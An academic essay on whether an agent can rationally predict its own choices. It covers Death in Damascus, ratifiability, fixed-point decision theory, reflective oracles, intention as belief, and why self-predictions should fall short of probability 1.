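new P(A) = (k · P(A) + C(A)) / (k + total of all the C's)

C(A) is the amount by which act A is better than the present state of indecision, or 0 if it isn't better. The constant k controls how slowly the agent changes its mind.

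Suppose the man begins with a 0.9 credence in staying. Staying is then worth 2.08 and fleeing 8.92. His state of indecision is worth 0.9 × 2.08 + 0.1 × 8.92, or about 2.76, so fleeing is worth about 6.16 more. If k is 20, his new credence in staying is (20 × 0.9) / (20 + 6.16), or 0.69. The next three steps take it to 0.63, 0.60 and 0.58, and it continues towards the equilibrium at 0.55. If k is 1, he overreacts. His credence in staying drops to 0.13, rises to 0.89, and keeps swinging between roughly those values. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the swings can't occur if the man adjusts his credences continuously, and that he is then sure to reach the equilibrium.

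When there are several equilibria, the one an agent reaches can depend on its initial beliefs. In Harper's example, the first player can take a payoff of 0.6 and stop, or make one of two moves, L and R, that the second player can't tell apart. L gives the first player 1 if the second player replies "left" and 0 if the reply is "right." R gives 0.8 or 0.2. If the first player starts out thinking that the three options are equally likely, and that the two replies are too, then L and R are both worth 0.5, and deliberation makes the player more and more certain of taking the 0.6. Harper argues that this is a mistake. If the second player gets to move, only L makes sense of the first player's turning down 0.6, so the second player should reply "left" and L is worth 1. The first player's growing certainty is stable and will turn out to be correct, but Harper thinks a rational player would have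 reached a better outcome.

An agent that understands its own rationality may not be free to hold just any belief about what it will choose. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) calls an act ratifiable if it is still the best act on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Suppose an agent knows in advance that it will choose an act with the highest causal value, and also knows how it will break any tie. Skyrms proves that it must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so an agent with this much self-knowledge must already be certain that it will take both.

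In Damascus, neither act is ratifiable, and no starting credence is consistent with the same self-knowledge. For example, suppose the man knows that he stays whenever his options are tied. They are tied when his credence that he will stay is 0.55, so he can work out that he will stay, and his credence should be 1. But at that credence he should flee. If he doesn't know how he breaks ties, 0.55 is the only credence consistent with knowing that he will choose an act with the highest value. Skyrms says of a similar example that self-knowledge "flirts with paradox."

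### What to do at 0.55

The man who has reached equilibrium thinks he is 55% likely to stay. He still has to stay or flee, and it is hard to see how this number helps him.

Soares and Levinstein suggest that the man toss a coin weighted to match his credences, because a rational agent's credences should be calibrated. If people in his position predictably stayed 90% of the time, a credence of 0.55 would be a poor forecast, and they ought to know it. This is a good argument about belief, but it doesn't make tossing the coin better than the alternatives by his own estimate. At equilibrium, staying, fleeing, and every random mixture of the two are each worth 5.5 to him. As Arbital's *Death in Damascus* points out, an agent needs an extra rule to make it adopt the one mixture that matches its credences.

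Other causal theorists give the equilibrium a smaller role. James Joyce holds that an agent should use all the free information that deliberation provides, which brings it to the equilibrium, and that it may then do either act. According to Soares and Levinstein, Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what the agent should believe, though Armendt reads him as recommending the matching mixture. Armendt doesn't think the agent has to reach equilibrium. If the man runs out of time when he is 90% sure of staying, he should flee, because fleeing is the better act given his beliefs at that moment. Armendt advises anyone who can see where deliberation is heading to "just pick."

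Picking is sensible when further thought would take a lot of time or effort, and it lets a causal agent avoid paralysis. But the equilibrium doesn't justify certainty about either act, and an agent that picks may not stick to its choice. In Arbital's example, a man who catches himself fleeing to Aleppo and reconsiders a second later will want to turn round.

The equilibrium also requires an odd estimate of the man's chances. To value each act at 5.5, he must put his chance of survival at 45% if he stays and 55% if he flees, although he knows that people in his position survive only 1% of the time. Arbital turns this into a bet. Suppose Death is never wrong and the man's credence is 50–50. As he chooses a city, someone offers him a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. He values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it, but he is sure to lose his dollar.

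A causal theorist could reply that the 55% is the chance that fleeing would save him, given where Death probably is already, and not a forecast. A case that Soares and Levinstein take from Arif Ahmed makes this reply harder to accept. Death is again never wrong, survival is worth $1,000, and travel is free. For $1, the man can buy a coin whose toss even Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of survival instead of certain death. On the causal calculation, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and going to at least one of the cities is always worth $500 or more, so he should not buy it. I would be surprised if many causal theorists facing Death followed that advice.

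In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz raises a different problem. Suppose Death can foresee with 100% accuracy how a state of indecision will turn out, but can foresee a straightforward decision with only 60% accuracy. Staying undecided then means certain death, while deciding firmly on either city gives a 40% chance of survival. It seems better to decide, but neither decision is ratifiable, since whichever city the man chooses, the other looks safer. One could avoid the problem by treating indecision as only a set of credences, which leaves nothing to resolve and nothing for Death to foresee. Schwarz replies by adding Death's sister, who strikes down anyone who ends up unsure of what they will do. He also wants decision theory to specify how an ideal agent behaves, not only what it believes about its behaviour. He considers several ways out, including that every option is forbidden,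 and isn't sure which is right.

### Choosing what to believe

Skyrms's agent revises its credence until it reaches a fixed point, which may not be a good one. Demski's fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) has the agent consider all the fixed points and choose the best. Demski credits the ideas to several people, Scott Garrabrant first among them.

In this theory, the agent doesn't begin with a probability for each event. It begins with a function b, which takes any set of probabilities p that the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be correct if it adopted them. The agent then follows two rules:

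1. It may adopt p only if b(p) = p.
2. Among the sets of probabilities that pass this test, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

For a robot that wants its motor to run, credences of 0, ½ and 1 all pass the test when the motor follows the cube-root formula. The robot adopts credence 1, and the motor runs. It needs no separate step in which it chooses an action, because its actions are simply the parts of the world that respond to its beliefs. (Some philosophers think of human intentions in a similar way, as beliefs that make themselves true.)

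In the Damascus case, the theory recommends staying. Suppose the man's credence that he will stay determines the probability that he does. Every credence in staying is then a fixed point. If he adopts credence s and Death is right 99% of the time, his expected payoff is 1.1s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + s. This is highest when s is 1, so he should be certain that he will stay.

The first rule excludes most wishful beliefs. The man can't adopt the belief that he will survive, because believing it doesn't make Death's predictions less accurate. The rule also explains how weakness of will can exist even in someone who predicts themselves well, contrary to a claim in *On decision-prediction fixed points*. As a commenter correctly objected, someone can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. If being certain of going to the gym gives someone only a 70% chance of going,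 that certainty isn't a fixed point, and they can't get themselves to the gym by adopting it.

The serious difficulty is finding out which fixed points exist. An agent can observe whether its motor runs, but not the probability with which it would have run under some other credence. Demski shows how this can let a false hypothesis survive forever. Suppose the motor follows the cube-root formula, and the robot gives equal weight to that formula and to a false one, which puts the probability that the motor runs at half the robot's credence. At credence 1, the true formula gives 1 and the false one gives 0.5, for an average of 0.75, so credence 1 fails the robot's test. Only credence 0 passes. The robot adopts it and the motor stays off, as both formulas predicted, so the robot never gets any evidence against the false one. An agent that never takes the $10 bill can stay wrong in the same way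 about what taking it would pay.

Demski argues informally that an agent could learn about stable fixed points. When the agent's credence is near a stable fixed point, outcomes are on average even closer to it, so hypotheses that pull towards that point gain support. Near an unstable fixed point, such hypotheses lose support. The reviewer who supplied the motor formulas does not object to limiting the agent to stable fixed points, and sketches how it could then learn which of two systems it controls. If one system keeps doing what the agent expects and the other behaves like a fair coin, the agent comes to believe that it controls the first.

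But the stable fixed points may be the bad ones. In Demski's example, a news network forecasts how many banks will face runs each week, and its forecasts frighten depositors. The network tries to be accurate and, when more than one forecast would be accurate, to choose the one with the fewest runs. The actual number is always about 5% higher than the forecast, so each honest correction leads to more runs. If the network matched each forecast to the previous week's total, the number of runs would double in about 14 weeks. The network could deliberately forecast 10% too few, but then its forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who realised this could add the 10% back.

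A designer could instead bias the robot's motors towards good outcomes, which would make the good fixed points stable. Demski objects that the designer would then have to build information about which outcomes are good into the motors. The stronger the bias, the more the motors determine the act, until the theory becomes an ordinary one in which the agent works out its beliefs and something else chooses the act.

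### Randomising to keep a prediction true

The defiant motor has no fixed point because its response jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) fills this gap by letting a predictor answer at random. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an idealised device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. The paper's oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, with any probability.

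A program can ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability above ½, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below ½, 1 − q would be above ½, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making q equal to 1. If q were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making q equal to 0. Only q = ½ is consistent, because the program then returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

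Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for every such question at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a version of Brouwer's for cases where several responses may be allowed. The rules either force the oracle's answer or allow it any probability from 0 to 1. They allow any probability at the threshold, so the response no longer skips over the fixed point.

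An agent can use the oracle to choose between a $5 bill, valued at 0.5, and a $10 bill, valued at 1. A small program returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½ and takes the $10 if the answer is yes. Since 0.75 is above ½, the answer must be yes, and the agent always takes the $10. If it also asks whether it will take the $10 with probability above 0.99, the answer must again be yes. So an agent with such an oracle can be certain of an easy choice in advance, and its choice can be random only when its options are tied.

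Causal decision theory gave the man in Damascus no guidance when his options were tied. In games between agents that use the oracle, its answers must be correct, and this requirement determines which random choices are possible. Fallenstein and colleagues use the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players were ordinary programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent. With the oracle, each chooses heads with probability ½. These agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

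Each player can therefore know the other's probabilities, and its own, without knowing what either will do. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they ask the same question, so consulting it about a tied choice doesn't reveal how the agent's own call will come out. This makes the oracle a weaker predictor than Death. If the man in Damascus used the oracle to choose at random, and stayed with probability 0.55, Death could learn that number from the oracle too, but he would predict the man's location correctly at most 55% of the time.

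## Does having made up one's mind justify certainty?

Most of the trouble with self-prediction arises while an agent is still choosing. Once it has decided and says "I will take the ten," it is no longer guessing how its reasoning will end, and Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction no longer applies. If an agent can ever be certain of what it will do, it seems most likely to be after it has decided.

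The case for certainty is weaker when time passes between the decision and the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows that they are forgetful. At breakfast they can be sure what they have decided and still doubt that they will post the bills.

### Knowing without looking

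In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) counts "I am going to post the bills" as a kind of prediction, alongside orders and estimates of the future. In her view, an intention differs from an estimate in how the speaker would justify it. Someone who says "I'm going to be late" might cite evidence, such as a traffic jam. Someone who says "I'm going to post the bills" would more likely say that they are due on Friday, which is a reason to post them but rather poor evidence that a forgetful person will do so.

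Anscombe thinks people similarly know what they are doing without having to look. She calls this practical knowledge, and compares it to that of someone who directs a project without seeing it and knows what is happening from having given the orders. She acknowledges the difficulty that nobody may have carried out the orders.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the shopping, the mistake is in the list, but if the man's own list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things. In her words, his mistake "is not one of judgment but of performance".

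This explains why someone who forgets the bills need not have reasoned badly at breakfast. But "I am going to post the bills" was still false. Anscombe lists two ways such a statement can be false, since the speaker may be lying or may fail to carry out the intention. A method gives reliable certainty only if it is never wrong, whether the error would lie in the judgement or the performance. Anscombe also refuses to protect practical knowledge from error by saying that what I "really" do is whatever I think I am doing.

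### Tamsin goes to bed

The philosopher David Velleman offers a different account, in which an intention is a belief about the future. In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton describes such an intention as an agent's belief that they will do something as a result of having that very belief.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates how this could work with Tamsin, who is somewhat inclined to go to bed and somewhat inclined to stay up reading. Velleman thinks agents have a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. If Tamsin believes she will go to bed, this desire gives her an extra motive to go, which may be enough to make her do so. If she believes she will stay up, it gives her an extra motive to stay up. So she would be right whichever she believed, like the robot whose motor runs if the robot is certain it will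 run and stays off if the robot is certain it won't.

Velleman concludes that Tamsin may believe either, even against strong evidence. He adapts a case from Anscombe in which a doctor tells a patient where a nurse will take them. The doctor may have conclusive evidence of where the patient will end up. But he also knows that the nurse will do whatever he says, so he would also be right if he named somewhere else.

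Fernandes objects that such beliefs are justified, if at all, only once the agent has formed them. This seems right. Before Tamsin decides, she knows that "I will go to bed" would come true if she believed it, but she knows the same about "I will stay up", so she has no grounds for believing one over the other. So an agent can't use Velleman's theory to predict its decision. At best, the theory explains why an agent is entitled to be sure once it has decided.

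Tamsin has this entitlement only if she knows that her belief would make itself true. She can't know this if somebody has glued her to the armchair or if she has almost no wish to go to bed. The forgetful person with the bills doesn't meet this condition, because believing at breakfast that they will post the bills may not be enough to make it happen.

Bratman also worries that if people want to do what they expect to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step should feel some pull towards tripping. Velleman needs to explain why expectations lead to action when they are intentions but not when they are ordinary forecasts.

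### Joyce's answer to Levi

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that an agent can't reach a deliberate decision without beliefs about its own decisions. Levi had criticised causal decision theory for requiring agents to predict their own acts. Joyce thinks that the theory doesn't require such predictions, but that an account of how decisions cause acts does.

In the model Liu and Price describe, Joyce distinguishes an act, A, from the decision to do it, dA. As the agent deliberates, its confidence in "I decide to do A" rises when A looks better than the alternatives and falls when A looks worse. Deliberation normally ends when the agent makes its decision by becoming certain either that it decides to do A or that it decides not to.

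Joyce sees why this might seem suspicious, since an agent that changes its mind goes from being certain that it has decided against A to being certain that it has decided on A without learning anything. With most beliefs, that would be wishful thinking. Joyce replies that a belief about one's own decision is self-fulfilling, so any increase in confidence supplies the evidence that supports it. As Fernandes reads him, the belief doesn't cause the decision but constitutes it, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. If so, Tamsin can't be wrong in believing that she has decided to go to bed, though she can still be wrong in believing that she will go.

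Joyce concludes that a free agent may ignore its earlier evidence about what it is likely to do while it is deliberating. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he applies the idea to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is ordinarily good evidence of what is in the opaque box. He argues that a deliberating agent can create new evidence that outweighs such earlier correlations.

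None of this yet makes the agent certain of the act. To get from the decision to the act, Joyce adds a condition called Efficacy, which implies:

P(A | dA) = 1 and P(not-A | d(not-A)) = 1

An agent that accepts Efficacy is sure that it will do whatever it decides to do, so its certainty about the decision carries over to the act. For Joyce, this is what it means for the agent to see the act as under its control. But Efficacy is an ordinary claim about how reliably the agent carries out its decisions. Evidence can count against it, and the agent's beliefs about its decisions, even if self-fulfilling, don't make it true. It is very nearly true of picking up a bill within reach, but clearly false of posting bills if the agent often forgets to.

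### Is the dispute only about words?

Liu and Price, who think that Joyce and Levi agree on most of what matters, begin with Frank Ramsey. He wrote in 1929 that a deliberating agent's own act is not "an intellectual problem" for it. The agent isn't trying to discover whether it will act, because it can make that true or false. For Ramsey, an intention isn't a belief, but forming an intention gives the agent evidence of what it will do, and the agent may then come to believe that it will do it.

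Joyce counts forming the intention as forming an unusual kind of belief that needs no earlier evidence. In both models, the agent settles what it will do by making up its mind, without having to infer it from its past behaviour. Liu and Price read Levi as ruling out only predictions from evidence, so on their reading he and Joyce mainly disagree about whether to call an intention a belief.

This is largely convincing, but Liu and Price themselves raise a question that isn't about words, which is why an agent should be free to ignore earlier evidence about what they will do. The fact that the agent's belief makes itself true doesn't explain this. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, yet someone could still have had good evidence beforehand about how the coin would land.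 They find the explanation in transparency, the idea that an agent answers "What will I do?" by considering what to do. On their view, a deliberating agent has stopped asking the question that the evidence bears on, which goes further than Joyce's claim that the agent has permission to ignore the evidence.

Both Ramsey and Joyce limit their claims to the choice the agent is making now. Joyce says the agent's freedom from earlier evidence doesn't extend to acts that depend on its future deliberations. Ramsey allows that a person can treat their own later conduct as an intellectual problem and ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", though only by regarding their future self as someone separate. A person who has just decided to give up smoking has good reason to ask this, and the decision doesn't settle the question.

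### From 100% to 97%

Suppose that the person with the bills is completely certain at breakfast of having decided to post them. They estimate a 99% chance that the intention will last until they reach the postbox. If it does, they think there is a 98% chance that they will carry it out, since they might find the box sealed or the bills still on the kitchen table. If they wouldn't post the bills without the intention, the chance that they will post them is

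0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702

or about 97%. They can therefore be certain of the decision and have a 3% doubt about the act. If there is some chance that they would post the bills anyway, it has to be added. For example, someone who drops the plan on the way to work might take it up again at lunchtime. If that would succeed half the time, it adds 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and the total is 97.5%.

A small doubt about one act becomes a large doubt about a long series of them. If someone resolves to walk every morning for 30 days and has a 97% chance of going each morning, they have only about a 40% chance of never missing a walk, assuming the mornings are independent. They probably aren't, since missing one walk can make it easier to miss the next, and forming a habit can make it harder to miss one.

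Some lapses are weakness of will, but others are sensible. If the bank writes to say the bills are already paid, the person should drop the plan. Bratman argues that intentions are useful because people tend to keep them without reconsidering, which lets them coordinate with others and with their own later selves. This helps explain how the probability that the intention lasts can be as high as 99%. But if it were 100%, the person would post the bills even after the bank's letter.

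Some philosophers think that intending to do something doesn't require believing that one will do it. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing that he is. One reply is that he intends only to try. This reply works less well for the bills, because a forgetful person may doubt that they will even remember to try to post them. A better reply, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that forming an intention makes someone more confident than they would otherwise be. The decision might raise the chance of posting the bills from 20% to 97%, which strongly supports the belief that they will be posted but doesn't make it certain.

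### Do we need to check our record first?

H. P. Grice complained that decisions would be "licensed wishful thinking" if they gave us beliefs about the future without enough prior evidence. He thought we instead infer what we will do from what we now want and what we know about our abilities. The calculation for the bills is roughly this kind of inference.

Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge, Hieronymi argues that we don't need such an inference because we are entitled by default to rely on our own agency. Until something shows us to be wrong, we can go directly from our reasons for doing something to the view that we will do it, without first gathering evidence that we are reliable. There is a good case for this. Someone who had to establish their reliability before making any decision could never start, because they would have to decide to collect the evidence.

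However, this entitlement lasts only until something shows us to be wrong, and a person who has left the bills on the table four times this year has been wrong too often to keep it. It also justifies only relying on a decision, not being certain that one will carry it out, much as people rely on trains without being certain that they will run.

Hieronymi's own examples show that someone can be certain about a choice without having made up their mind. In one, a trusted friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You believe the friend, although you haven't decided and don't yet see the reasons as the friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you trust the friend's judgement even more.

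In the other, the walker loses the resolve to go out at 7:30 and decides to stay on the couch. But the walker has paid neuroscientists to bring about a decision to go every morning, and so remains confident of a change of mind. At 7:30 the walker reluctantly decides to go, and goes out. These cases supply what Hieronymi needed to show that certainty doesn't make deciding pointless, because the walk still depends on a decision the walker hasn't yet made. They also count against treating a decision as proof of what one will do, since at 7:25 the walker has decided to stay in but is right to expect to go out.

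### When to plan around oneself

Berislav Marušić describes a marathon runner who had kept only 30% of past exercise resolutions. He thinks it is somewhat evasive to predict from evidence what one is free to decide, because doing so treats the act as though it weren't up to oneself. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White responds with the example of someone who wants to ring their mother on Mother's Day but usually ends up saying something cruel. This person can predict that they will be cruel again and still accept that the cruel words would be their own choice. They deny only that a resolution made before the call would settle what they say during it.

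White agrees with Levi and Spohn that a prediction of the choice one is now making is no help in making it. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and take that as a reason to get up. If it persuades you, the prediction is no longer right and the reason disappears. But a prediction of what you will do later can bear on what you should do now. Say that a kind phone call is worth 10, an email 6, and a cruel call −10. If the chance of staying kind is p, ringing is worth

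10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 6 only if p is above 0.8. Someone with a 97% chance of keeping their resolution should ring, and someone with a 70% chance should send the email. Neither of them needs to be certain.

White thinks expected value isn't all that matters, because expected value alone would also excuse Pierre. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets, and a friend has told him an embarrassing one and expects him to keep it. He expects to let it out sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. He may be right that he would let it out eventually, and telling it now may be better than telling it later for no benefit. But his wish to be popular was never a good enough reason to betray a friend, and expecting to fail doesn't make it one. White's rule is that an expected failure can justify a second-best plan only through reasons that don't conflict with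 the best plan. Sparing one's mother's feelings passes this test, since it is also a reason for a kind call. Pierre would pass it too if he told the secret now to avoid telling it later, when it could do his friend more harm.

Predicting a failure can also make it more likely. White describes Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she thinks she will probably relapse and wants to save $10. She would be less likely to relapse if she threw the pack away. The person with the bills can likewise improve their chances by leaving the bills on top of their shoes. Hieronymi also recommends such strategies, but regards the need for them as a sign of weakness of will. People who use them plan around their later decisions as if someone else would make those decisions.

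Other failures are harder to prevent. White imagines a criminal called Green who is standing outside a police station and expects that if he goes in to confess, he will leave without saying a word. White is willing to grant a view of intention on which Green can't rationally intend to confess while he believes this. But confessing may matter so much that Green should go in anyway, and he can decide to go in while doubting that he will say anything.

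## Should a prediction about oneself ever get probability exactly 1?

An agent has little reason to round a 97% chance of posting the bills up to 100%. Rounding is more tempting when its hand is already over a $10 bill, because it might be 99.9999% sure it will take the money and see little point in tracking the remaining one in a million.

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving probability 0 or 1 only to statements that logic alone makes false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who once begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The case for the rule rests on how agents learn and on how much harm a false certainty does.

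### Why a probability of 1 never comes down

When an agent learns e, the usual rule tells it to replace its credence in a hypothesis h with

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

If P(h) is 1, then P(e | h) equals P(e), so the result is 1 for any e that had a probability above 0.

Suppose an agent starts with a one-in-a-million credence that it will take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill. After it acts, a camera shows it holding the $5 bill, a picture 10,000 times as likely if it took the $5 bill as if it took the $10 bill. The picture multiplies the odds by 10,000, from about 1 to a million to about 1 to 100. A second, independent camera with the same picture raises them to about 100 to 1, so the agent is now 99% sure that it took the $5 bill. An agent that started at 0, certain it would take the $10 bill, stays at 0 however many times its odds are multiplied by 10,000, and has to conclude that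 every camera is wrong.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a related guarantee that an agent loses if it gives a hypothesis a starting trust of 0. They treat each hypothesis as an expert, which the agent trusts more whenever it predicts better than the agent does. If the agent's starting trust in expert h is π(h), its total prediction score never falls more than log(1/π(h)) behind the expert's. For example, if one expert predicts that the agent takes the five whenever it is tired, and the agent's starting trust in that expert is 1 in 1,000, the agent falls at most 6.9 points behind, using natural logarithms. If the starting trust is 0, there is no limit to how far behind the agent can fall.

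### What a false certainty costs

Those points come from the logarithmic score, which penalizes a prediction by −ln p, where p is the credence the agent gave to what happened.

| Credence in taking the ten | Penalty if it takes the ten | Penalty if it takes the five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01005 | 4.6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Over a million correct predictions, an agent loses about 10,050 points with a credence of 0.99, 1 point with a credence of 0.999999, and nothing with a credence of 1. An agent this reliable therefore gains a lot by moving from 0.99 to 0.999999. Moving from there to 1 saves it only one more point over the million predictions and risks a penalty that no number of correct predictions could make up for.

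Even a credence of 0.999999 is too high for a less reliable agent. If the agent takes the five once in every hundred choices, its average penalty is 0.056 with a credence of 0.99 that it won't take the five, and 0.138 with a credence of 0.999999.

The infinite penalty depends on the choice of score. Another common score, which Demski and Garrabrant use in a card game, squares the gap between the credence and the truth value. The penalty for a false prediction is then 1 if the credence was 1, and 0.98 if it was 0.99. For the agent that errs once in a hundred choices, the average penalty rises only from 0.0099 with a credence of 0.99 to 0.0100 with a credence of 1. So caring about accuracy isn't enough to show that certainty is disastrous.

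Betting gives a better reason to treat 1 as special. Suppose the agent has picked up a bill but hasn't looked at it, so a bet can no longer affect its choice. To win $1 if the bill is a ten, an agent with credence p should be willing to risk up to p/(1 − p) dollars. The limit is $99 at 0.99 and $999,999 at 0.999999. At 1 there is no limit, so the agent should stake everything it owns to win a cent. Most people who call themselves certain would refuse that bet, which suggests their credence is a little below 1.

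### Exceptions to the rule

Conditioning, the usual rule for learning, produces certainties. After an agent conditions on e, its credence in e is P(e | e), which is 1. So if an agent notices that it has decided on the ten and conditions on this, it becomes certain that it has decided on the ten.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different rule for evidence that leaves some doubt. The agent raises its credence in e to a value q below 1 and then sets

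new P(h) = q · P(h | e) + (1 − q) · P(h | not-e)

Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it has decided to take the ten. If it would take the ten with probability 0.9999 after deciding to, and with probability 0.5 otherwise, its new credence in taking the ten is 0.999 × 0.9999 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.9994. An agent can therefore keep Cromwell's rule despite this objection, but only if it gives up simple conditioning.

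The rule already makes an exception for logical truths, since it would be odd to doubt that 1 + 1 = 2. This exception doesn't cover an agent's predictions about itself, even though a program's output follows from its code. Logic guarantees only that if the agent's code is S, its input is X, and a machine correctly runs S on X to the end, then the agent takes the ten. The agent can give this statement probability 1 and still doubt that the conditions hold. Coherence requires only that it be at least as confident that it will take the ten as it is that all the conditions hold.

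No agent can fully follow the rule when there are uncountably many possibilities. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a probability above 0. A line has uncountably many points, so if an agent may choose any of them, almost every point must have probability 0. With two bills, or any finite number of options, the agent can always leave some probability for each.

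Levi objected to the premise that certainty is permanent. He thought an agent could be absolutely certain of something and later have good reason to withdraw the belief, which is different from conditioning on new evidence. For example, an agent that is certain it took the ten might look down and become equally certain that it is holding a five. It then has to give up one of the two beliefs. Levi's view answers the argument about learning, provided there is an account of when an agent should withdraw a certainty and which one it should withdraw. It doesn't protect an agent that, before looking down, bets everything it owns on having taken the ten.

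"I will take the ten" isn't a logical truth, one of infinitely many possibilities, or, before the agent acts, something the agent has observed. Anyone who gives it probability 1 therefore has to show that nothing could go wrong between a correct calculation and the act.

### How a sound prediction can still be false

An agent can reason without error about what its code does with a given input and still be wrong about what it will do:

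- **It may be wrong about its code.** The file it read could be an old version, or the program that translated the file into machine instructions could have a bug.
- **Its hardware may fail.** A cosmic ray could flip a bit between the calculation and the act.
- **Its input may change.** Someone could swap the bills, or the agent could hear a remark that it hadn't allowed for.
- **Something may interrupt it.** The power could go off, or another person could take the ten first.

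Suppose the chances of these failures are 1 in 10,000, 1 in a billion, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The chance that at least one occurs is at most their sum, about 0.0016, so the agent can be at least 99.84% confident of taking the ten. It may be entitled to more confidence, because an agent with a slightly different program could still take the ten. Better hardware would make almost no difference to this total. Acting sooner would help more, since it leaves less time for the input to change.

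The agent can check for some of these failures, but checking can't make it certain. To compare its code with a reference copy, it has to run a checking program on the same hardware whose reliability is in doubt. A second checker has the same problem. A commenter on *Embedded Agency* extended this doubt from hardware to code, writing that it "would seem dogmatic" for an agent that is part of the world to be certain that it knows its code perfectly, or that it is a computing device at all.

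A programmer could give the agent probability 1 that its code is S. If the code is S, the agent is certain and right. But it is right because the programmer was careful, and if someone later patches the code, the agent will keep believing that it runs S whatever it observes. Some doubt about code and hardware is therefore reasonable, though it doesn't by itself fix how the agent compares its options.

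A language model can produce different outputs when run again on the same input. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical results, partly because graphics chips carry out many calculations at once. In its experiment, GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but all three runs gave the same number of valid test cases for only 33 of the 43 requirements, and those test cases could still differ.

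*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much token probabilities vary from run to run, using several models and kinds of chip. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly change, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 can change significantly. A rerun is therefore a good guide to a model's next token when one candidate is far ahead, but less so when the choice is close. A long answer has many chances to include a close choice, and one different token early on can change everything after it.

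### Knowing what one believes, wants and can do

People can't read their own code, and they may not know their own minds well enough to be certain of even an easy choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, argue that we identify even our own credences, utilities (how much we value each outcome) and available acts imperfectly. An agent that was certain of all these, and of what they made it rational to do, could be certain which of its acts was rational. But nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, so people can't be certain of their exact credences.

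Isaacs and Levinstein build on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who calls a condition luminous if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. Williamson argues that no condition is luminous, apart from trivial ones, and that none has probability 1 on the agent's evidence whenever it holds. His argument depends on gradual change, as when a diner's preference for red wine fades over an evening until they prefer white. At the last moment when they still prefer red, their state of mind is almost exactly what it will be a moment later, when they don't. If they are confident at that moment that they prefer red, they are right, but they would be equally confident a moment later, when they would be wrong. So they don't know that they prefer red, even though they do prefer it.

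The limits of introspection matter most when a choice is close. Someone whose choice depends on whether a credence is above 0.524 may be unable to tell whether it is. The same is true of the agent that takes the $10 only while its credence is below 0.8. An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill may be unsure whether it values the $10 twice as much or only 1.9 times as much, but it takes the $10 either way. The argument from introspection is weaker for programs than for people, because a program can look up a stored credence to nine decimal places. The program still relies on its memory and hardware to retrieve the number correctly.

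An agent may also be unsure what its options are. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, says an option's description should include nothing the agent is unsure of. "Take the ten" fails this test if someone may have glued the bill to the table, and "reach for the ten" fails if the agent's arm may not move. But the descriptions must also be detailed enough to distinguish each available act from the others. Schwarz thinks these demands often conflict, and proposes adding a special set of "virtual" options to the model of a rational agent.

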